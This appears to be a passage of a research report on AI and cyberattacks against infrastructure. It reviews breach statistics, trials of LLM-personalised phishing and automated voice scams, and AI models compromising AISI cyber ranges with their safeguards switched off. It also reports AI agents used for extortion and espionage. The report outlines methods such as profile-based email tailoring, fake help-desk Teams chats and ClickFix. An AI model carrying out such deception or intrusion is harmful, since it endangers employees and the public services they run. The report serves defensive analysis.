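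In both utilities and transport, the two leading patterns are complex intrusions, which combine several techniques, and simpler attacks on web applications. Social engineering comes third in utilities and is not in the top three in transport. These patterns describe whole attacks, so they don't show how the attacks began. Manufacturing may be a better guide to how attacks begin at organisations with a lot of OT, since factories run many of the same kinds of controllers. Verizon puts exploits at 38 per cent in manufacturing, phishing at 13 per cent and credential abuse at 11 per cent.

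Even the utility figures provide little information about small water systems, which make up most of the water systems in the United States, because Verizon does not know how large the organisation was in 533 of the 597 breaches.

### Hard cases

Many cases do not fit neatly under deception or technical attack, and a firm's percentages depend partly on where it puts them.

Attackers can buy passwords from brokers, groups that specialise in gaining initial access and sell it to other criminals. In the offers that Verizon examined, an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. The median ransom, $139,875, would pay for about 200 ordinary accounts, so a gang could afford to buy many that led to nothing.

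The gang's first step is credential abuse, but the broker who sold it the credentials may have got them through phishing, malicious software that collects saved passwords, or a software flaw. If the town's water plant loses its data this way, investigators must trace the sale to learn whether the attack began with a deceived person or a software flaw. Mandiant may classify such a case as prior compromise, which Kutscher says was the way into 30 per cent of its ransomware cases, twice the previous year's share.

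It is hard to trace how an attack began, even when a password leaked shortly before it. Among ransomware victims whose passwords had leaked during the year, Verizon found that half had a leak in the 95 days before the attack. Those leaks may have given the attackers access, but small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so some would have come shortly before an attack by chance.

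Utilities and mining companies use cellular routers to connect distant sensors, and Verizon warns that some old models still have their factory passwords and a management page open to the internet. Its scans in 2025 found between 45,000 and 50,000 outdated wireless modems with such a page exposed. Attackers use devices like these to hide where their attacks on others come from. Logging in with a factory password is a technical attack, because it exploits a weak setting and deceives nobody. An analyst looking for human causes could just as reasonably call it human error, since someone failed to change the password, and so count the same case as evidence that people are the weak link.

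Verizon describes a method in which an attacker signs an employee up for so many mailing lists that the inbox fills with junk. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then messages the employee on Microsoft Teams and offers to fix the problem. The employee shares control of the computer, and the attacker uses it to explore the network. The remote-control tool may be part of the operating system and the company may have approved it, so no malicious program has to run.

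This is entirely social engineering, and in Verizon's terms it is pretexting. Yet the technical traces may look like ordinary IT support. Expel (2026), a company that monitors clients' systems, files similar Teams chats under "targeted attacks" on computers, because the attackers pick particular organisations and return to them. Targeted attacks rose to 38.4 per cent of its incidents on staff computers in June 2026. Fake IT staff caused most of that rise, although the category's name does not indicate this.

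North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Local accomplices look after the laptops the employers send. Verizon estimates that the workers used about 15,000 stolen identities, typically three to five each, so there would be several thousand workers at most. Most of the activity Verizon found was aimed at earning wages, and it could not confirm reports that the workers also help government hackers gain access.

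This is social engineering because the recruiter is deceived, although the deception may take weeks and happen before the attacker has touched a computer. The company then issues a real login, so the attacker doesn't have to steal or guess one. If the worker later copies files, an investigator could record the theft as insider misuse, which Verizon leaves out of its first-step figures. If a utility hired such a person as a remote programmer, it would have been deceived, but the case would not be counted as phishing or pretexting.

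Some more ordinary forms of deception are also counted under other labels. In a trick known as ClickFix, attackers show the user a fake test for telling humans from robots, with instructions to paste in a command that downloads malicious software. Verizon files this under "baiting", separately from phishing and pretexting. Cisco Talos counted three "drive-by" compromises in early 2026, a label that suggests a technical attack on anyone who visits a web page. In the example Talos gives, an attacker set up imitations of a software company's website and pushed them to the top of search results. Anyone who downloads a program from such a site has been deceived, so adding phishing to pretexting undercounts social engineering.

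### What breach data leave out

An incident-response firm sees only the organisations that hire it. Technology companies were the largest group in Kutscher's Mandiant data, with 17 per cent of cases, followed by financial firms with 14.6 per cent. A town's water plant may have little in common with either, and may not be able to afford an investigation. Verizon reduces this problem by combining data from many contributors, but the contributors change, so a difference between years can reflect who sent in data rather than a change in attacks. Some ransomware gangs also invent victims or repost old ones to look more successful.

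Investigators also sometimes lack records of how an attack began. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, but Mandiant found that intruders using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, by which time the evidence of how they got in had often gone. In the second quarter of 2026, Cisco Talos found inadequate logging in 42 per cent of its cases, including servers that kept security records for only a few hours. In several of those cases, it could not establish how the attack began.

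These gaps probably don't affect every method equally. A phishing email may stay in the victim's mailbox for months, while a phone call leaves no trace on the network, so investigators learn of it only if someone remembers and reports it. Exploits against gateways and routers can also be hard to reconstruct, because these devices store little data and often can't run ordinary security software. Email phishing may therefore be overrepresented among known cases, compared with phone deception and exploits, by an unknown amount.

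For infrastructure, the biggest limitation is the definition of a breach. Verizon counts a security event as a breach only if it has confirmed that someone unauthorised obtained data. Anything else that harms a system or its data is an "incident". The confirmed theft of a water plant's customer list is therefore a breach. If an intruder stops the plant's pumps through an exposed controller but takes no data, that is an incident, and it does not count towards the 31 per cent or the 62 per cent even if the town loses its water.

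The incident figures do not fill the gap. Of the 638 incidents that Verizon recorded at utilities, all but 41 involved confirmed disclosure of data, and those 41 may include attempts to overload a website with traffic as well as attacks on equipment. The full report says information on OT incidents is "often sparse" and has not grown enough for a detailed analysis.

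## Whether AI makes deception cheaper and more effective

Researchers can isolate the effect of AI by sending AI-written messages to some people and human-written ones to others. Breach counts don't allow this, because attackers' methods, defences and counting rules all change from year to year. But researchers usually track people only as far as clicking a link, which is an early step in an attack. Several of the largest trials also took place at universities, whose staff may behave differently from water plant staff.

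### A trial on 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran the largest test so far of phishing emails that AI had tailored to each recipient. They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, where 7,741 researchers, administrators, technicians and student workers must take part in phishing training. A week before the first message, staff received notice of the exercise and advice to delete suspicious emails, but no exact dates.

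Web searches found public information linked to 4,010 of the email addresses, so the other 3,731 employees could receive only generic messages. The team compared four kinds of email.

| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
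| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The human-written generic email was a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service, and the AI-written one invited staff to a survey. To personalise a message, software searched the web for the recipient's email address, and AI models condensed the results into a profile. Another model then chose a plausible sender and wrote the text, usually about a conference, a collaboration or university business. These were small open models running on the team's own hardware, which an attacker might prefer because no AI company would see the work. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote the last group of emails from the same information, spending five minutes on research and two on writing per person.

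AI made no visible difference to the generic emails, which drew clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients overall. The gain came from researching each recipient. This fits the expectation that AI would do little to improve mass phishing, although topical messages may be an exception. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial on about 9,000 employees of a large public university. In a scenario built on current events, AI-written emails did significantly better than human-written ones.

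The size of the gain in Braunschweig depends on which emails are compared. The preprint and the final paper both give a 2.74-fold increase, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an August notice from one of the research institutes behind the study, gives 2.4-fold. The higher figure compares all personalised emails, including the 99 that a person wrote, with all generic ones (10.8 against 3.9 per cent). The lower figure matches a comparison of the AI-personalised emails with the human-written generic one (10.0 against 4.1 per cent). The 10.0 per cent is a share of emails sent, whereas the other rates in the table are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it would be 10.4 per cent.

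Neither comparison is quite fair, because employees with no public information about them received only generic emails and clicked on them less often. Among employees with public information, 32 of the 547 who received a generic email clicked (5.9 per cent), and AI personalisation raised clicks about 1.8-fold from that rate. Because so few people in the comparison group clicked, any increase from about 1.3-fold to 2.5-fold would fit the data. The emails also differed in subject, and some staff may have found a conference invitation more appealing than a password reset.

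BIFOLD suggests that the true effect is larger, because staff had been trained and warned and the models were simple. The training and warning probably reduced clicks on every kind of email, so without them the click rates would be higher but the ratio between them might not change. The simple models are a better reason to expect a larger effect, since ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models in a small side test.

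More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. About 12 per cent of employees with short or medium profiles clicked on them, but only 6.3 per cent of those with the longest profiles. People with long profiles were no warier of generic emails: ten out of 183 clicked on one, the same number as among people with short profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from the facts in them, which made the emails less personal. A few facts about each person may be enough, so a utility can't count on a sparse staff page for protection.

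Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, also found that extra detail adds only a little. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project, then had an AI model write phishing emails using increasing amounts of this information. Each of the three added layers of detail raised the average rating for convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100. The odds of a participant saying they would open the link rose by 28 per cent per layer, roughly doubling from the least to the most personal email. Participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the survey is a better guide to what makes a message plausible than to how many people would click.

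Wrong or vague details made participants suspicious, as did requests that came through an unusual channel. An email to the water plant's engineer about a pump replacement that finished last year might do worse than one that doesn't mention a pump. As the emails became more detailed, participants who would not have clicked also became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. That helps the attacker, because colleagues who get the next email haven't been warned.

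### AI against human experts

In Braunschweig, the human writer got more than twice as many clicks per email as the AI. Only 99 of the human writer's emails arrived, so their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 per cent, but even 17 per cent is well above the AI's rate.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found no such gap. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The share of each group that clicked was 12 per cent for an ordinary scam email, 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited.

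The results differ mainly because the human experts had different tasks. In Heiding's experiment, they wrote one email for their whole group, in which an eminent researcher offered a few places on a multidisciplinary project. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, based on a detailed profile. The equal scores therefore show that automated, closely tailored emails can match one good general email, but they don't show whether AI writes as well as an expert who has the same facts, which the Braunschweig team tested.

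A formatting fault in the link may also have raised the click rate for the expert emails. It affected 11 of the 24 emails, and 72 per cent of the people who received those clicked, compared with five of the other 13, or 38 per cent. In any case, with about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent. The AI could therefore have been clearly better or clearly worse than the experts without the experiment revealing it.

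The models differed as well. Heiding's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest commercial models of 2024, to write the emails, whereas the Braunschweig models were small enough to share one graphics card. All of these are far behind the models of late 2026. An earlier experiment with the same lead author, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), gives some idea of the trend. AI-written emails drew clicks from 30 to 44 per cent of recipients, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules. The gap had closed a year later, but the human-written email was also different and did worse than the earlier ones.

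A better sign of progress is how much correction the AI's work needed. Heiding's team would have left 71 per cent of the 2024 emails unchanged, compared with 25 per cent of those from 2023. Most of the changes they did make were to a word or two, though they were judging their own tool's output.

### The price of a tailored message

The evidence on cost is much more consistent. Czybik and colleagues spent about $20 on web searches and an estimated $100 on computing to produce 4,010 personalised emails, or $0.03 each. The work took about 50 hours on one graphics card, while the human writer needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails. Heiding and colleagues reported a computing cost of $0.04 per email. When two of them tried to match the tool's research and writing by hand for four targets, it took them an average of 34 minutes per target.

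Lower costs can make up for weaker persuasion. Heiding's team values an attacker's time at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage, or $2.25, the worldwide average. Seven minutes of human work on a Braunschweig email would cost about $4.00 or $0.26. At a click rate of 24.2 per cent, each click would cost about $17 or $1.10, while each click on an AI-personalised email cost about $0.30. AI was therefore cheaper per click even at the lower wage.

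This advantage depends on having many people to write to. Suppose an attacker wants to get into one particular water plant with 40 employees. At the Braunschweig rates, AI emails would get about four clicks and human-written ones nearly ten. Writing all 40 by hand would take less than five hours, so the attacker would have little reason to accept the weaker emails to save perhaps $160. AI makes more sense for an attacker looking for any vulnerable utility among thousands.

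Heiding's team estimates that building the tool also takes 260 hours of skilled work, worth about $16,000, although AI coding tools have probably reduced that since. Checking the tool's emails by hand adds one to three minutes per target and hardly improves the click rate.

### Phone calls and long conversations

Deceiving someone by phone used to require a human caller throughout the call, because the caller has to respond immediately to whatever the victim says. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system from commercial services to replace the human caller. One service transcribed the victim's speech, a language model wrote a reply while playing a character such as an official, and another service spoke the reply in a synthetic voice.

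The system phoned 240 volunteers, who played employees of an invented company with sensitive information to protect. It got such information out of 52 per cent of them. The rate was 77 per cent among those given no warning about such calls and fell as the warnings became more explicit, to 33 per cent among those given the strongest. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

These figures call for more caution than the email results. The volunteers were protecting somebody else's imaginary secrets and knew they were in an experiment. Real help-desk staff have more to lose, but they may also be busier. Every group spoke to the machine, so the trial doesn't show whether a human caller would have done better. It used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now old, so a current system should at least respond faster and more naturally. The trial does show that an automated caller could hold a conversation well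 enough to extract information for about a dollar, which weakens the old rule that telephone deception doesn't scale.

Newer research on synthetic voices tends to measure whether people can recognise them, not whether people do what the caller asks. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to the recorded openings of scam calls, before the caller asked for anything. But an employee may obey a voice that sounds slightly odd, or refuse one that sounds perfect because the request breaks a rule.

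*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend or court people for weeks and then steer them towards fake investments. In the experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages for a week with two partners. Both were presented as human, but one was an AI agent. The volunteers trusted the AI significantly more, and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent for the human partner.

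In a group of 22, that is about ten people compared with four. The setting was friendly chat rather than work, so an engineer might respond differently to a stranger who asks about pumps. Still, this is the only one of these experiments where AI clearly outperformed people, perhaps partly because an AI agent doesn't get tired or lose track of what someone told it earlier.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent of the staff did the early work of finding victims and building trust, mostly by following scripts. The interviews show that such operations already use language models widely. If the models can take over most of this work, attackers could spend weeks building trust with targets who used to be worth only a single email. A contractor with remote access to several utilities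 would be an obvious target.

### What defenders report

*Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 297 heads of security by the research company Gartner, conducted from March to May 2026. Over the previous 12 months, 41 per cent had recorded at least one incident in which an employee faced a deepfake on an audio call, and 36 per cent at least one on a video call. 58 per cent reported deception by voice call or text message, and 79 per cent email phishing or a related fraud.

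A survey like this can show that many organisations believe they have encountered deepfakes, but not how often the deepfakes worked. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) describes the same 41 per cent as "attempts", which could include a call that the employee ended after ten seconds. A company with one such call counts the same as a company with 500. The published answers also don't compare these organisations' experience with the previous year's, so they can't establish a trend.

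Respondents also may not have known whether a voice was faked. Few companies record every call, and an employee who has just followed an impostor's instructions may prefer to believe that the voice was a perfect imitation. Undercounting is just as likely, because nobody reports a fake they never noticed. With 297 respondents, chance alone could shift the result by about six percentage points, but misclassification could shift it much further.

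Gartner analyst Craig Porter expects most attacks to keep relying on users, stolen credentials, weak account recovery procedures and familiar technical methods, and doesn't predict that deepfakes will take over.

Counts of AI-written email have a similar weakness, though one suggests a sudden change. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* reports that the security training company Hoxhunt classed fewer than 5 per cent of attacks as AI-generated for most of 2025. The share jumped to 56 per cent of reported attacks in December, then declined slightly in early 2026. Hoxhunt sells training against such attacks, and well-made AI text may be impossible to tell from human writing. A single widely used phishing kit could also have caused the jump. But if the count is even roughly right, attackers adopted AI quickly and late in the year, and most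 breach statistics for 2025 predate the change.

### From a click to a compromise

An employee who clicks a phishing link has not yet given anything away. In a typical credential theft, the attacker still needs the password, a way past any MFA and an account that leads to something useful. The Braunschweig team didn't test these later steps, as their links led to a page that explained the exercise.

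Heiding and colleagues include the gap in their estimate of a phisher's income:

expected revenue per email = m × p × q

Here m is the money from a successful deception, p the chance of a click, and q the chance that a click leads to payment. The experiment measured p. The researchers found no credible estimate of q, so they used figures from online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. They set m at $136, a figure for ordinary fraud.

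With these assumptions, AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. At the lowest value of q, an expert writing messages by hand would earn $1.40 an hour less than the global average wage, while an automated operation would earn $21 an hour more. But to recover the cost of the tool, the automated phisher would need to target about 2,800 people at the highest value of q and about 46,000 at the lowest. The range is this wide almost entirely because what happens after the click is unknown. The model also leaves out attacks aimed at disruption, which may be the greatest concern for a water utility.

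The same unknown determines how much AI personalisation matters to an organisation. Suppose an attacker emails all 50 employees of a utility, and each decides independently whether to click. With a generic click rate of 4 per cent, the chance of at least one click is 87 per cent, and a personalised rate of 10 per cent raises it to 99 per cent. If one click were enough to get in, the utility would have been at high risk even before AI. Now suppose that only one click in 50 gives the attacker a working login. The chance of at least one working login is about 4 per cent with generic emails and 10 per cent with personalised ones. AI therefore increases the risk most, proportionally, for organisations whose other defences stop most clicks from doing harm, although those organisations are still much safer than the rest.

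A phishing email must also get past filters before anyone can click on it. The Braunschweig team had exempted its emails from the university's spam filter. When it exposed 3,949 of them to the university's security systems, the systems flagged one. Language models may catch more. Heiding's team found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are far too few to estimate the rate of false alarms, and a filter that blocked even one genuine email in 20 would be a nuisance at a utility that needs to hear from its suppliers.

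Kutscher's judgement for Mandiant, that basic failures rather than AI explain most breaches of 2025, comes from practice rather than experiment. Investigators can usually identify such a failure, but can seldom tell which tool wrote the message that exploited it. The judgement is therefore good evidence that attackers didn't need AI in 2025, but weaker evidence that AI didn't help them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions from that year, both of which Anthropic investigated. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In both cases, the AI mainly found weaknesses, entered networks and took data. The cases count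 against a broad reading of Mandiant's judgement, but they provide little evidence on whether AI deceives people better.

### Separate answers on cost, scale and persuasiveness

AI does make deception cheaper. Researching and writing a tailored email took a person 7 to 34 minutes in these experiments, and AI does it for a few cents. The saving matters most to fraudsters who write to thousands of people, and least to a group that plans to spend months inside one utility.

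AI also removes most of the limit on how many targets an attacker can pursue, at least by email. The country's thousands of small water systems were once protected partly because they were not interesting enough to research, but an attacker could now send each of them a tailored email for less than the price of a used car in total. One remaining constraint is the supply of public information about staff. The Braunschweig team found such information for only about half the staff even at a university, where people have professional reasons to be visible. Automated calls are technically ready to be used in the same way, but the evidence that they work comes from role-play.

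AI-personalised emails are probably about twice as persuasive as generic ones. However, AI did worse than skilled people given the same facts in the largest email trial, and it did better only in one small study of friendly conversation. Most of these experiments used models from around 2024, so stronger models may already have changed that result. Phishing's share of breaches has stayed flat, which gives no sign yet of a jump in its success. Attackers who could never have hired a good writer have the most to gain from AI.

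## Whether AI makes technical attack harder or easier

The forecast that attackers will turn to people depends on technical attack getting harder as defenders use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Defenders have begun to do this on a large scale. But attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and a fix protects a water plant only once someone there installs it.

### AI that finds flaws for defenders

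In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could secure their own software. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

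Some partners were impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that in under three weeks, Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems).

The programme also paid for a great deal of extra searching, so a rise in flaws found does not prove that the model is much better at finding them. According to the startup AISLE, cited by Epoch AI, even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted in a large program. Still, if AISLE is even partly right, attackers did not need access to Mythos Preview to begin searching.

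The best support for the hardening forecast may come from the code library curl, in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before Glasswing. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those earlier tools. Another explanation for the result is that the earlier tools had left little to find, which is what should happen if repeated checking makes flaws scarce. But few programs get as much attention as curl, and a stronger model might yet find more flaws in it.

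OpenAI's cyber defence programme for infrastructure offers $1 billion in credits, model access, training and technical support over six months, starting in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Grid operators and local governments are also eligible. Small utilities mostly buy their software, so they can seldom fix its code. They would probably gain more from using AI to look for exposed devices and weak settings, which they can correct without waiting for a vendor.

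Better email filters protect against deception rather than technical attack, though they are often part of the case for hardening. Mandiant credits them with much of the fall in email phishing. Technical progress can therefore make people, as well as machines, harder to reach.

### From a flaw to an exploit

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which means working out exactly what to send to the program so that the flaw gives the attacker some control. Epoch AI assessed the two skills separately and found a clear advance only in exploit writing.

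Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a competitor at the time, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI could not say how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws on a fixed budget, because no comparable test left the best models much room to improve. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were in judging how serious a flaw was and raising fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check each report.

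In several of the tests, the model is given a description of a known flaw and has to write an exploit for it. An attacker is in a similar position when a vendor announces a patch, because the announcement and the patch both contain clues to the flaw. Models that are better at writing exploits therefore make the days between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

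### Patches that arrive late

Organisations were getting slower at fixing software flaws even before Project Glasswing. Verizon found that in 2025 they fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already exploited, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

Organisations may have fixed as many of these flaws as in the previous year, but the median organisation had 50 per cent more to fix. At the overall fix rates Verizon reported, an organisation with 100 flaws in the first year and 150 in the second would have fixed 38 and then 39, so the number left open would have grown from 62 to 111. This calculation is rough, because it applies an overall rate to a typical organisation, but it suggests that the limit was the capacity to install fixes. If so, AI that finds more flaws will lengthen the backlog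 unless it also speeds up testing and installation.

Even immediate patching would not stop every attack. Kutscher reports that the average time to exploit a flaw has fallen to an estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins, on average, a week before the vendor releases a patch. The average alone is not enough to support his conclusion that this now happens routinely, because a few extreme cases can change it greatly. If attackers exploited one flaw 59 days before its patch and four others six days after theirs, the average would also be minus seven, even though prompt patching would have protected against four of the five.

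Attackers also have a reason to save a flaw nobody else knows about for valuable targets, since each use risks exposing it. A town's water plant is therefore more likely to be attacked through a flaw after the patch is out, when many groups can copy the exploit. The 43-day figure is probably more relevant to that plant than the figure of minus seven days.

These figures describe 2025, when AI mostly helped attackers with tasks they already knew how to do. The median malicious AI user Verizon studied sought help with 15 documented techniques. Less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malicious software Verizon observed used techniques with no more than one known example.

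### What AI can do on a test network

Tests in 2026 went much further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and tests whether an AI model can reach a goal inside them without human help. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A later version succeeded more often and also finished a range that simulates an industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

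AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design, and the builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run.

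| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

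Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model's fastest run cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the cost fell by about 60 per cent between versions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the cyber range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

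Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
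- Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems had only the patches available before September 2026.

Other simplifications may have made the attack harder. The network was small and lacked the forgotten servers and old software that build up in a real organisation and give intruders more to try. The absence of defenders is also more realistic for infrastructure than for a bank. Dragos estimates that few OT networks have meaningful monitoring, so an intruder in a small utility may well face no defenders.

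Zero Energy had no real users either, and the models could not have telephoned a help desk, so the test does not directly compare deception with technical attack. It does show that an AI model could take over a carefully secured network by technical means alone, for less than a quarter of the $700 that brokers typically charge for one stolen account. An attacker would have further expenses, such as getting around the safeguards, gaining a foothold and turning the access into money.

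GPT-6 Astra could compromise Zero Energy every time, but it did not always succeed against real products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 per cent and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category, "Elite".

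How long they will remain so is uncertain. AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. Newer models have since exceeded the projections.

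### Attacks so far

Attackers have been slower to take advantage than these tests might suggest. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. By early November, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

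Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This is compatible with the earlier reports, since attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would once have done by hand. The agency also said that AI was reducing attackers' costs, largely because ready-made hacking software was easy to combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

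Developers of the most capable models can restrict who uses them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but nobody can restrict an open model once people have downloaded it. In 2025, AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and later measurements showed a smaller gap. AISI warns that those measurements don't predict how soon open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Restricting access may therefore give defenders a head start of only months. A browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the patch to most users in that time, but a water plant may need longer to patch its systems.

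Defenders also have less freedom than attackers to use AI, and Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because of this imbalance. An attacker loses only one attempt if an AI agent crashes a server, but people at a plant have to approve and supervise what a defensive agent does, because stopping the wrong pump would cause the kind of harm the agent is meant to prevent.

### Why industrial equipment gains least

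Finding flaws faster helps protect OT less than office computers, because much of the delay in patching OT comes after the vendor has written the fix. A controller may also stay in service for fifteen or twenty years, several times as long as an office laptop, and its maker may stop issuing updates long before the plant replaces it. A flaw found after updates stop has no patch, so finding it helps attackers more than the operator, who can only shield the device or replace it.

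Updates to supported equipment often have to wait for a planned shutdown. Installing one can mean restarting a controller, which interrupts whatever it controls, and a faulty update might stop a pump or disturb the chlorine dosing. Engineers therefore test updates first, ideally on spare equipment, which a small utility may not own. Some engineers also need the vendor's approval, since an unapproved change could void a support contract.

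Suppose a vendor normally takes 30 days to write a patch and AI cuts this to one day. An office that installs the patch 43 days after its release would be exposed for 44 days instead of 73, a reduction of 40 per cent. A plant that shuts down once a year would wait six months on average to install it, so its exposure would fall by only 14 per cent, from about 212 days to 183. A second shutdown each year would reduce the plant's exposure more than instant patches would.

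Old protocols, the rules by which devices exchange commands, are a different problem. Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common in industry, and its original form cannot check who sent a command. If an intruder reaches a controller that uses it and sends a properly formed instruction to open a valve, the controller will open the valve. The device is working as its designers intended, so there is no programming error for AI to find and no simple patch to install. The operator has to replace the protocol or keep outsiders from reaching the device, so taking controllers off the internet, as CISA advised after the Minnesota attack, can help more than any update.

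*Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article Siemens Energy contributed to POWER Magazine, says AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy supplies equipment to utilities, so it has an interest in urging them to invest. Recovering from an attack is also different from patching a flaw, but planned shutdowns, testing and limited staff could slow both.

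OT can still benefit indirectly, because most OT incidents begin in the remote-access services, login systems and gateways around the equipment. Staff can usually patch these without stopping the process, so a utility with limited time would do well to fix them first.

### A rush of attacks before flaws become scarce

AI could make technical attack easier for some years and harder afterwards. Software has accumulated flaws for decades, and at first AI finds them faster than organisations can install the fixes. Later, if defenders keep searching, there should be fewer flaws left to find.

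A simple model gives an idea of the timing. Let S be the number of flaws in a program, r the share of them that defenders find and fix each year, and n the number of new flaws that programmers add. Then:

flaws next year = S × (1 − r) + n

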